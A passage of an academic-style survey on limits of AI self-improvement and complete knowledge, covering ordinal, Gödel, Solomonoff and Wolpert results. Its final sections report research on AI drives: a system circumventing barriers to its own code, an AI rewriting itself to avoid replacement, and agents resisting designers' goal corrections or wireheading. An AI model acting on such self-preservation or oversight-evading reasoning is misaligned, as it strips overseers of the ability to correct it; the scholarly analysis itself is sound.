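Finally, a system can rely on tests instead of proofs, as the experimental Darwin Gödel Machine does. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well it will keep improving itself.

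### Alexander's argument from descending ordinals

Each generation in the chain has weaker axioms than the one before. Samuel Alexander argues in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) that a similar loss is unavoidable when machines design their successors alone, and that every such line must therefore end.

His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω + ω. Counting up through the ordinals can go on forever, but counting down always ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω must land on a finite number, such as a million, and from there at most a million steps remain.

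An idealised machine's score depends on how large an ordinal it can correctly describe. Suppose one machine, the parent, designs another, the child, without help. The parent knows the child's code and knows that all the child's descriptions will be correct, so it can describe the first ordinal larger than any the child will ever describe. For example, if the child can describe every finite number, the parent can describe ω. The child therefore scores lower than its parent. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, a line in which each machine designs the next alone has to stop.

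The argument puts no fixed limit on the number of generations, since a line that starts at ω can be as long as anyone likes. A lower score does not make the child worse at practical work, because the measure ignores speed. The conclusion depends on the parent fully understanding and trusting what it builds. If the parent found the child by trial and error, or if the child learns from outside signals, the parent may be unable to describe the larger ordinal. Alexander himself makes an exception for a child with several parents, none of which needs to know everything that went into it.

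### Can a program add anything to itself?

Yampolskiy reports Matt Mahoney's formal definition of recursive self-improvement as an endless sequence of programs, each of which outputs a successor that serves the same goal better. Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n.

Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recreate the nth program by running the chain. The shortest description of the nth program is therefore longer than that of the first by at most roughly the number of bits needed to write n. This is about 20 bits for a million generations and about 30 for a billion.

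A trivial program can satisfy the definition. Suppose the goal is to output large numbers. Program i multiplies its input by i and, on request, prints a copy of itself with i + 1 in place of i. Each generation does better at the goal than the last, forever, although only the value of i changes.

Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's bound to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if knowledge means information that nobody could derive from the starting program. But the bound doesn't limit skill. A complete table of perfect checkers play is enormous, but its complexity is low because a short search program can generate it. A program that works out the table becomes unbeatable while gaining almost no complexity. Storing the results of a million coin tosses adds about a million bits of complexity but no skill. The bound also applies only to a closed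 system, because each bit that a program receives from outside can add up to one bit to its complexity.

Yampolskiy claims that a system can already do anything that a system it builds could do. This holds only if capability means everything a program could compute with unlimited time and memory. But time matters in practice. Suppose a program needs a year to solve each puzzle of a certain kind, then spends a day rewriting itself so that each takes an hour. Even if we credit the old program with solving the first puzzle in 25 hours, because it did the rewriting, the new program can solve 24 more the next day. Those would have taken 24 years without the rewrite.

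Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine with gains of this kind in mind. He points out that some general problem-solving methods are optimal only if one ignores constant factors, which typically make the methods far more than 10^1000 times slower.

### Can a program understand itself?

Yampolskiy also collects arguments that a system can't understand itself well enough to improve itself. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a machine's complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself. A complete model of itself would fill its memory and leave no room for the results. The model would also have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end.

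A program can't contain a full copy of itself, but it can avoid the infinite regress by containing instructions for making one. Anyone who follows this instruction, for example, will reproduce the whole of it: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Programmers call a program that reproduces its own code a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general theorem, which lets a program obtain its own code and use it in any computation. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a set number of steps.

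A program can't always predict what it will do, because it could respond to the prediction by doing something else. Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, also implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance. The impossibility argument holds if understanding means complete foresight, but improvement requires much less. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine proves that it is worth doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, without calculating how much reward it will earn either way.

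The squirrel raises the separate, practical question of whether understanding can keep pace with complexity, and none of these theorems answers it.

### A threshold for self-improvement

In the late 1940s John von Neumann proposed that machines above a "critical size" can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, while smaller ones can build only simpler machines. He linked this threshold to self-reproduction and designed a machine with three working parts and a tape that describes them. A controller directs the other two parts to copy the tape and build a new machine from the description, then attaches the copied tape to the new machine. If a random change to the tape alters a part that isn't needed for reproduction, the offspring inherit the change, and evolution can begin.

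Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI has a similar threshold, which depends on introspection, defined as a system's ability to simulate its own workings accurately enough to find and correct faults. They conjecture that below the threshold, errors accumulate and performance levels off or declines, while at or above it, each round of self-improvement brings real gains.

Zhang and colleagues study an idealised program that reads its own code, simulates it for a while, evaluates the result and then modifies the code. They prove that this program can eventually turn into any other program, including one without the original's safety rules. In the proof, the program counts through all possible texts, and its evaluator accepts every one. Reaching a particular text of 1,000 bits could take around 10^301 steps, which fits Mahoney's bound. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the changes will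 be improvements. Zhang and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to prove that no evaluator can recognise improvements in every case.

Another theorem shows that if a system can work out and carry out any edit to itself without receiving its code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and machinery to interpret it. This is the closest the paper comes to proving that a threshold exists, but the theorem applies only to systems that can make every possible edit, and a system might improve for a long time without that ability. The theorem also excludes random mutation, which Zhang and colleagues class as degenerative. Yet random mutation allows von Neumann's machines to evolve, and biological evolution has produced more complex organisms without any organism planning its own mutations.

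If a proof searcher finds the modifications and a proof checker evaluates them, the idealised program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's guarantee of optimality then applies, but the program stops modifying itself when its axioms can't prove that any further change would be useful.

The claim that a system decays below the threshold and makes lasting gains above it remains unproved, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual. They cite the tendency of current language models to stop improving after a few rounds of self-correction, but unreliable feedback could explain this just as well. They also accept that model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. A system above the proposed threshold could therefore still decay if it learned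 only from its own output.

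## Can knowledge be complete? Results from logic and learning theory

A program that has stopped rewriting itself may still have plenty to learn. Whether its learning also ends depends on what there is to know, and "complete knowledge" can mean at least four things.

John Conway's Game of Life provides an example of each. It is an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Someone who knows these rules knows *all the laws* of this world. Knowing *all the facts* would mean knowing the state of every cell at every tick for one particular starting pattern. Knowing *all truths* would also include mathematics, such as which of the infinitely many starting patterns eventually die out, and no program can work this out for every pattern. To know *everything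 that matters to a goal*, such as keeping something alive forever, it is enough to know that a two-by-two block of live cells never changes.

An agent can know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of someone who hears the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines both primes, but the listener may have no way to find them. In many formal models of knowledge, however, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

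### Final opinions and endless questions

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the best-known example of an all-knowing mind in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In the passage Wolpert quotes, an intellect knows every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment. If it is also vast enough to calculate everything else from this knowledge, nothing is uncertain to it, and it sees the future as clearly as the past. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this ideal.

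The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. He answered the objection that some historical facts are lost beyond recovery by saying that, for any given question with a clear meaning, it is unphilosophical to suppose that investigation would not settle it if carried far enough. But this hope applies to each question separately. Someone who writes out 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will reach every number but will never have written them all. Similarly, inquiry could eventually settle each question even if there is never a time when it has settled them all.

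In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler described an "Omega Point" at the end of the universe, by which time life will have stored everything that it is logically possible to know. Tipler later based this on a collapsing universe in which life performs infinitely many computations before the end. Even if the physics were right, knowledge would be complete only at the end point.

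Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If it knew today what it would discover tomorrow, it would already have made the discovery. Nicholas Rescher, in *The Limits of Science* (1984), took up Kant's principle that every answer raises new questions. David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is very optimistic about solving problems and holds that solutions always bring new problems, so people will always be at the beginning of what they could know.

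Peirce's and Rescher's views can be reconciled. If each answer raises a new question and inquiry eventually settles each question, then inquiry never ends, but no question stays open forever. New questions can also keep arising after all the laws are known. Players of the Game of Life, for example, have known its rules from the start and still find new patterns.

### Why no list of axioms yields every truth

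Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list (Walsh, 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*). Every such theory leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and none can prove its own consistency.

For theories that prove only truths, the first theorem follows from Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. (If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.) Statements about halting translate into statements about numbers. Suppose a theory proved every true statement of the form "this program never halts". Then one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching the theory's proofs. Either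 the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. Since no such method can exist, the theory must leave some truths unproved.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. A theory T that proved its own consistency would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing statement as an axiom. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let Con(T₀) be the statement that no proof from T₀ ends in 0 = 1.

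1. T₀ does not prove Con(T₀).
2. T₁ consists of T₀ and Con(T₀). It proves Con(T₀) in one line but does not prove Con(T₁).
3. T₂ consists of T₁ and Con(T₁). It proves Con(T₁) but not Con(T₂), and so on.

Each addition is reasonable, because anyone who accepts the existing axioms as true already has reason to think they don't contradict each other. The process also continues past the finite steps. The theory T_ω contains every axiom from T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and it proves that each of these theories is consistent, but it doesn't prove its own consistency. Adding Con(T_ω) gives T_(ω+1). This sequence can continue because it counts up through the ordinals, whereas Alexander's line of machines counted down and had to stop.

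The sequence is a clear case of open-ended growth in knowledge. Each new theory proves something its predecessor could not, and if T₀ is true, so are all the others. But if a program generates the sequence, a program can also list everything the sequence proves. Gödel's theorem then applies to the sequence as a whole, just as it applies to T₀.

Outside signals don't change this if they come from another program, because the two programs together amount to one program, and the theorem applies to that too. A mathematician, however, might supply an axiom that the system would never have added.

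### Reaching any truth, but not every truth

In 1939 Turing studied how much the sequence could prove if it continued past the finite stages. He considered universal statements, which claim that every number has some property that a program can check. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Turing proved that every true universal statement has a proof by stage ω + 1 of some version of the sequence.

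Con(T_ω) has different versions because it has to refer to a particular program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs list the same axioms, and T_ω cannot always prove that they do.

A simplified version of Turing's trick exploits this. A program lists the ordinary axioms of arithmetic while it checks the even numbers one by one. If it ever finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. If the conjecture is true, this never happens and the program lists only the ordinary axioms. If we now add an axiom saying that the program's list is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture follows, since a counterexample would have put a contradiction on the list. But only someone who already knows that the conjecture is true can know that the program lists only the ordinary axioms. Turing saw this problem and, in a remark Walsh quotes, called his theorem "of no value".

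The theorem also doesn't cover statements such as the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. No finite check can show that there are no more pairs beyond a given number. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount that Turing hoped to cover these statements too by adding, at each step, every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that this doesn't work but a slightly stronger step does.

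Feferman's step is called uniform reflection. For each property φ, it adds the statement that, for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. A theory may prove that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on, without proving that all numbers have it. Uniform reflection lets the next theory prove the general statement whenever it can prove that all the separate proofs exist. With this step, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof in some version of the sequence.

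The sequences can be short. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that length ω + 1 is enough for any true statement that begins with "for every" and alternates between "for every" and "there is" up to three times. This covers the twin prime conjecture, if it is true. Five alternations take at most ω² + 1, and seven take at most ω³ + 1. They regard these bounds as a negative result because a suitably contrived sequence can make the number of steps small, so the number of steps needed to reach a truth doesn't measure how deep it is.

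No program can use Feferman's theorem to collect all the truths of arithmetic. The description of the sequence in his proof contains hidden information, so choosing the right description may require already knowing the answer. A program could try every description, but some of them would encode false statements. If someone built the Goldbach program around a false conjecture, its list would contain 0 = 1, and assuming that the list was consistent would "prove" the conjecture. Using a single description also fails, because a program could list the resulting theorems, and no program can list all the truths of arithmetic.

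Feferman proved that some paths through the ordinals lead to every arithmetical truth. However, Walsh explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. Each truth lies on some path, but no program could follow a path to all of them. This is a mathematical version of the gap in Peirce's hope.

In practice, mathematicians extend their axioms without these tricks. Walsh describes a pattern among the "natural" theories they have studied. These theories seem to form a single line ordered by strength, and their consequences for arithmetic do not conflict, even when the theories contradict each other about infinite sets. Self-improving systems that started from different axioms might therefore agree on more and more arithmetic without completing it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has a precise definition of "natural", and Walsh allows that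 the pattern could be an illusion caused by too few examples.

### Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths

The philosopher Patrick Grim questioned whether there is a definite totality of truths for an all-knowing mind to know. His *There Is No Set of All Truths* (1984) relies on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. For example, a set of three things has eight subsets, including the empty one.

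Suppose there were a set of all truths. For each of its subsets, there is a truth about whether that subset contains, say, the truth that 2 + 2 = 4. Each subset gives a different truth, so there are at least as many truths as subsets. But by Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, so there can be no set of all truths.

Alvin Plantinga replied that a mind could know every truth without there being a set of them all. Whoever is right, the argument has little bearing on machines. A machine records its knowledge in finite strings of symbols, and there are far fewer of these than subsets of an infinite set, so most of Grim's truths cannot be expressed in them. The sentences of one precise language do form a set. For a machine that works in such a language, Gödel's theorem is the more important obstacle, because it shows that there are truths the machine can write down but not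 prove.

### Can anything inside the world know all its facts?

Laplace's intellect has a different problem if it is part of the world it predicts. Wolpert studies "inference devices", a general model of anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. A device has a setup, which includes the question it is considering, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, there is a setup with which it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history of the universe with that setup.

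Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. Suppose someone asks Laplace's intellect at dawn, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes. (Wolpert's version concerns the state of the universe at noon, which the intellect's answer affects.) The proof needs no assumptions about chaos, quantum mechanics or computing power, so the result holds even in a finite, deterministic universe. Adding a second intellect to infer what the first can't doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device that also fails to infer something.

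The second theorem is that no two devices can infer each other if setting up one places no restriction on how the other is set up. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". They can't both be right, because their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right. In a group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) also proves that a universe can contain at most one "strong" inference device, Wolpert's counterpart to a universal computer.

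These theorems rule out perfect knowledge of all the facts by a system inside the universe, but the gap may be small. In the first theorem, the question that the device cannot answer correctly is about the device itself. Another device may be able to answer it. The same device may also be able to answer it a minute later, but it will then fail on a question about that later answer. Wolpert writes that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense". A system could fail on these questions and still predict the weather, the markets and every other machine that cannot predict it.

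### Why a learner can run out of mistakes

The prospects for complete knowledge are better for laws. AIXI learns about its world using Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives a computable process a starting weight of 2^(−K) if its shortest description has K bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with the first limit on the method's errors, which he found fourteen years after proposing the method.

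Consider a world that produces an infinite sequence of bits by a fixed program. At step t, let p_t be the probability that the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes next, so that its error is 1 − p_t. The bound is

Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ K ln 2,

where the sum runs over all time and ln 2 is about 0.693. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it with an added constant, which allows for different ways of setting up the method. For a world with a 100-bit description, the total error without that constant is at most about 69. The predictor can therefore give the wrong bit half the probability or more at most 138 times in an infinite future.

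*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives the bound in a few steps:

1. The true process starts with weight 2^(−K), and it gives probability 1 to everything that happens. The predictor's probability for the whole sequence can therefore never fall below 2^(−K).
2. That probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln p_t is at most K ln 2.
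3. Each error 1 − p_t is no greater than −ln p_t, so the total error is at most K ln 2 as well.

The total error is limited because each error removes some of the limited weight on false hypotheses. Suppose there are only 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely. If half of the remaining sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, the predictor's error is 1/2, but the next bit eliminates half of them. This can happen only ten times before one sequence is left, for a total error of 5. If only the true sequence has the correct next bit, the error is almost 1, but that bit eliminates all the others.

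If the world is partly random, the predictor can learn the odds of a coin toss but can't foresee each result. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar finite bound on the total expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. A predictor could therefore have complete knowledge of the laws, in this sense, and still be unable to predict many facts.

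### What finite error leaves open

The bound sets no date by which the predictor will have made its last serious mistake. For example, a sequence of a trillion zeros followed by ones forever has a short description, but the predictor will still predict another zero with near certainty when the first 1 arrives. It can't calculate how many such errors remain because K is not computable, so it may have learned everything it needs to predict its world without being able to determine that it has.

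The bound also assumes that the laws have a finite description. If a coin's chance of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1, it may have infinitely many digits with no pattern, and each further digit takes more tosses to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows that for laws with continuous constants like this one, the bound on total error grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations. Learning could then continue forever, with smaller and smaller gains.

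Worlds that follow a rule only part of the time are also harder. In an otherwise random sequence where every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11, the second bit of each pair is predictable, and the method's error on those bits tends to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some computable patterns of this kind, the errors add up to infinity, although their squares have a finite sum. Errors that shrank like the terms of the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) would behave this way, since the squares of those terms add up to about 1.64.

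The largest practical gap is that no real system can run Solomonoff's method exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines predictors that come close. It measures their shortfall by log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. If the total extra loss, averaged over all worlds by their weights, is at most η bits, then the total squared error in every computable world is still finite, but it can include an extra term of around η × 2^K, where K is the length of the world's description in bits. For η = 0.001, that term is about 1,000 in a world with a 20-bit description and about a billion in a world with a 40-bit one.

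The extra error comes from situations that are rare on average but certain in some particular world. Suppose an opening sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Guessing blindly for the next 1,000 steps adds at most 0.001 bits to a predictor's average loss. But in a deterministic world that always begins with that sequence, the predictor makes 1,000 blind guesses and accumulates a squared error of 500. Averaged over all worlds, though, the extra error stays proportional to η. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why learned models can do well on broad benchmarks but badly in unusual environments. For a self-improving system, a good average record would be weak evidence that it had learned the laws of its own world.

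### What a knowledge-seeker does when nothing is left

AIXI seeks knowledge only as a means to reward, but some theoretical agents pursue it for its own sake. Laurent Orseau introduced an entropy-seeking agent in 2011 and, with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, an information-seeking one in 2013. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the entropy-seeking agent chooses actions whose results it finds hard to predict, while the information-seeking agent chooses actions that it expects to change its beliefs about which world it is in.

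In a world without randomness, the two goals coincide, because an unpredictable result always eliminates some hypotheses. Suppose an agent of either kind begins with 1,024 equally likely deterministic worlds. It has 10 bits of uncertainty, and a test that splits the candidates evenly is worth 1 bit. After ten such tests it knows which world it is in, and every further action is worth exactly zero. Its goal then gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, or to do anything at all. Whatever rule it uses to break ties decides what it does next. (With infinitely many candidates it may never get that far, since the information it can still gain may shrink without reaching zero.)

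If the world contains a fair coin, the entropy-seeking agent gains 1 bit from every toss and may go on tossing forever, even though the results teach it nothing about how its world works. The information-seeking agent has no reason to toss a coin it already knows is fair. If it didn't know the odds, it would toss the coin for a while, gaining less from each toss as its estimate improved.

The information-seeking agent therefore has a natural stopping point, while the entropy-seeking agent does not, although both seem to want to know as much as possible. This is because the first values knowledge of the laws, while the second values any fact it could not predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says the advantage of such agents is that they can concentrate entirely on exploring, since they have no other reward to balance against it.

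AIXI does have to strike this balance. It explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and Genewein and colleagues note that it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. Suppose a system must choose repeatedly between two treatments and knows that the first works 90 per cent of the time. If it also knows that the second works between 10 and 40 per cent of the time, finding the exact figure would not change its choice, so it already knows everything that matters to its goal. If the second might work 95 per cent of the time, further tests could be worthwhile. But stopping does not prove that a system's knowledge is complete. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior also stops exploring, because it wrongly expects disaster if it tries anything new.

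### The limits on superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as neither omniscient nor omnipotent and list six kinds of limit that would apply to it. The last column of the table shows which kind of knowledge each limit most directly restricts.

| Limit | Example | Knowledge restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light | All facts |
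| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take time if no simulation is precise enough | Facts and laws that depend on slow experiments |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy do not allow every logically possible arrangement of matter | Laws that only an impossible experiment would reveal |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Instruments have finite precision | All facts, and exact constants in laws |
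| Computational complexity | Some solvable problems take too much computation in the worst case | Truths and predictions that require long calculations |
| Logic | Gödel's theorem and the halting problem | All truths |

Genewein and colleagues point out that the list doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. Limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions may work well in practice. Incompleteness is even less of an obstacle to most practical goals, since an engineer rarely needs to settle every question in arithmetic.

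### Which kinds of completeness survive

No system that follows a program can prove all truths, however often it improves itself. A system inside a world also can't be certain of answering every factual question about it, even with unlimited computing power. These results allow knowledge to grow indefinitely but don't guarantee that it will.

Complete knowledge of the laws remains possible in a qualified sense. An ideal learner in a computable world makes only a finite total error, so its predictions eventually become as good as the world allows, although it may never be able to confirm this. Complete knowledge for a goal is the easiest to reach. A perfect checkers player has it, but a system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible never will. Whether a system runs out of useful things to learn therefore depends partly on its goal.

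## Why a system might choose to stop

A system's goal also affects whether it has any reason to keep improving itself. The argument for endless improvement assumes that a system that can build a better one will do so unless something prevents it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known defence of this premise, but he also made a second claim, which gives some systems a reason to stop. (In this debate, saying that a system "wants" something means only that it acts in ways likely to bring it about.)

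### Two drives that can conflict

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to self-improve. A chess program that learns faster will play better in every later game, and greater ability helps with almost any other goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions odd exceptions, such as the goals of using few resources or being as unintelligent as possible.

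In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro adds that designers would find this drive hard to block. If they denied a capable system access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and even if they made it averse to changing its code, it might build other machines to run an improved version.

His second claim is that systems will protect their goals, because an agent judges its plans by the goals it has now. An agent that loves books would consider it a disaster to become one that burns them, even if the new agent were very good at getting what it wanted. Omohundro allows three exceptions: a goal that refers to its own stored form, a goal that takes up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile, and a change made to influence others. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge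 would harm it, and show this to its rivals to deter them.

Omohundro also expects self-improvement to make systems more alike. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on every trip. A self-improving system would look for such flaws and remove them where the fix didn't take too many resources, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, with one utility function and consistent probabilities. This convergence is much weaker than the one Yampolskiy describes, because two systems could both fit this pattern with different code and opposite goals. In this picture, a system's goals would be final, but its capability could keep growing.

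A system's drive to improve itself conflicts with its drive to preserve its goals when a rewrite might change those goals. Omohundro expects the system to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before it changes anything. If some risk remains, it may do better not to make the change.

### What a 1 per cent risk does

If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of altering the agent's goals, the chance that the goals remain unchanged after n rewrites is 0.99^n. That is about 90 per cent after ten rewrites and falls below 50 per cent after 69.

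Whether an agent should stop rewriting itself depends on how much the next rewrite would improve it. Suppose that, judged by its present goals, its future is worth 1 if it stays as it is and 0 if its goals change. A rewrite that has a 1 per cent chance of changing its goals, and otherwise makes it more effective by a fraction g, has an expected value of 0.99 × (1 + g). This is more than 1 only if g is above about 1.01 per cent.

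If the first rewrite adds 20 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the fifth adds 1.25 per cent and the sixth only 0.625. The agent therefore chooses to stop after five, although it could still build a better successor. By then it is about 44 per cent more effective than at the start, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it still has its original goals.

If every rewrite makes the agent 2 per cent more effective, however, it never stops. After 69 rewrites, its goals have about a 50 per cent chance of having survived, but if they have, it is almost four times as effective, so the expected value is nearly double what it was at the start. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000, yet the expected value is higher still. Each rewrite looks worthwhile by the agent's current goals, even though a long enough series will almost certainly destroy those goals.

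An agent whose goal is something it either achieves or doesn't can reach a point where a risky rewrite no longer helps. Once it is 99 per cent sure of success, a rewrite with a 1 per cent risk of changing its goal can't improve its chances, because even a successor certain to achieve its goal would have only a 99 per cent chance of having the right one.

The gain needed to justify the risk also depends on what the altered agent would do. It is about 0.5 per cent if the altered agent would still produce half as much of what the original wanted, and about 2 per cent if it would work against the original's goals as effectively as the original worked for them.

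### Salib's argument for a plateau

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, argues that the risk of creating a more capable successor with different goals would deter most AI systems capable of improving themselves. Salib thinks an AI has the same reason to fear such a successor as people have to fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from theirs.

Salib argues that an AI may fail to pass on its goal even if it trains its successor on the same objective, because the goal a system acquires may differ from its training objective. Suppose a designer rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The successor is better at making paper clips, but it wastes metal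 that the first AI wanted bent.

Salib cites an experiment in which a system learned to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An AI couldn't easily copy a goal acquired this way into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

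Whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor, which means making sure it shares the AI's goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. If the AI can align a successor before it sees the danger, it never has a reason to pause. He thinks the most likely order is seeing the danger, then self-improvement, then alignment, because ordinary people can understand the danger, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

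Better verification would shorten the pause, and Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successors has no need to stop. In the example above, cutting the risk per rewrite from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 keeps the goals' chance of survival above one half for 6,931 rewrites instead of 68. But if the gains keep halving, the agent still stops after eleven rewrites. If verification improves enough to halve the risk with each rewrite (1 per cent, 0.5, 0.25 and so on), the risks total at most 2 per cent, so the goals have at least a 98 per cent chance of surviving an endless series of rewrites. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but an agent weighing risks doesn't need certainty.

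An AI could also start with safer changes, such as running on faster hardware or making exact copies of itself. Salib doubts that these are safe. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy will aim to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two will compete. Much faster hardware could change which strategies work best, and that might change the AI's priorities. These risks are real but less direct than the risk from retraining, and they don't apply to every goal. A copy would pose less risk to an AI whose goal was to maximise bent metal, whoever bent it. Safe early gains could also make an AI better at checking riskier changes later.

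The calculation also changes if not improving is dangerous. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by a system with other goals, and a rewrite would remove that threat. It should accept the rewrite even at a 40 per cent risk to its own goals, because they would then have a 60 per cent chance of surviving instead of 50. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is already safe from replacement.

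### Which agents protect their goals

So far the agent has judged every rewrite by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would judge rewrites this way. At each step, the paper's agent chooses an action in the world and can also choose the policy or utility function it will use from then on.

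Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. A command replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value, 1. Suppose each game counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, so a perfect score forever is worth 10. The agent wins 60 per cent of its games, so playing on is worth 6. After the change it would have no reason to play well and would win only 5 per cent, which is worth 0.5 by its original goal. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, and each values the change differently.

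| Agent | How it values the future | Playing on | Changing the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour will stay the same | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its behaviour will change | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the undemanding utility function is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent. After the change, the agent might care only about surviving to keep its maximum score, or it might not mind being shut down. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. Every policy the realistic agent adopts will be as good as the first, judged by its original goal. An agent that acts optimally would not hand control to a policy that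 does worse by its goal, because doing so would itself be a poor choice. By induction, the next policy is also optimal, and so is every policy after it.

The realistic agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, so its program can keep changing while its goals stay the same. But it will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its original goal. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it has an incentive to stop that learning and keep the goal it started with. It may even remove its own tendency to explore, and so end its learning early, because exploring usually lowers the reward it expects.

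The theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best action and knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when the agent makes small errors. If its actions fall short of the best by up to ε, its worst-case loss of value by step t grows like ε/γ^(t−1), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to the maximum of 10 by step 67.

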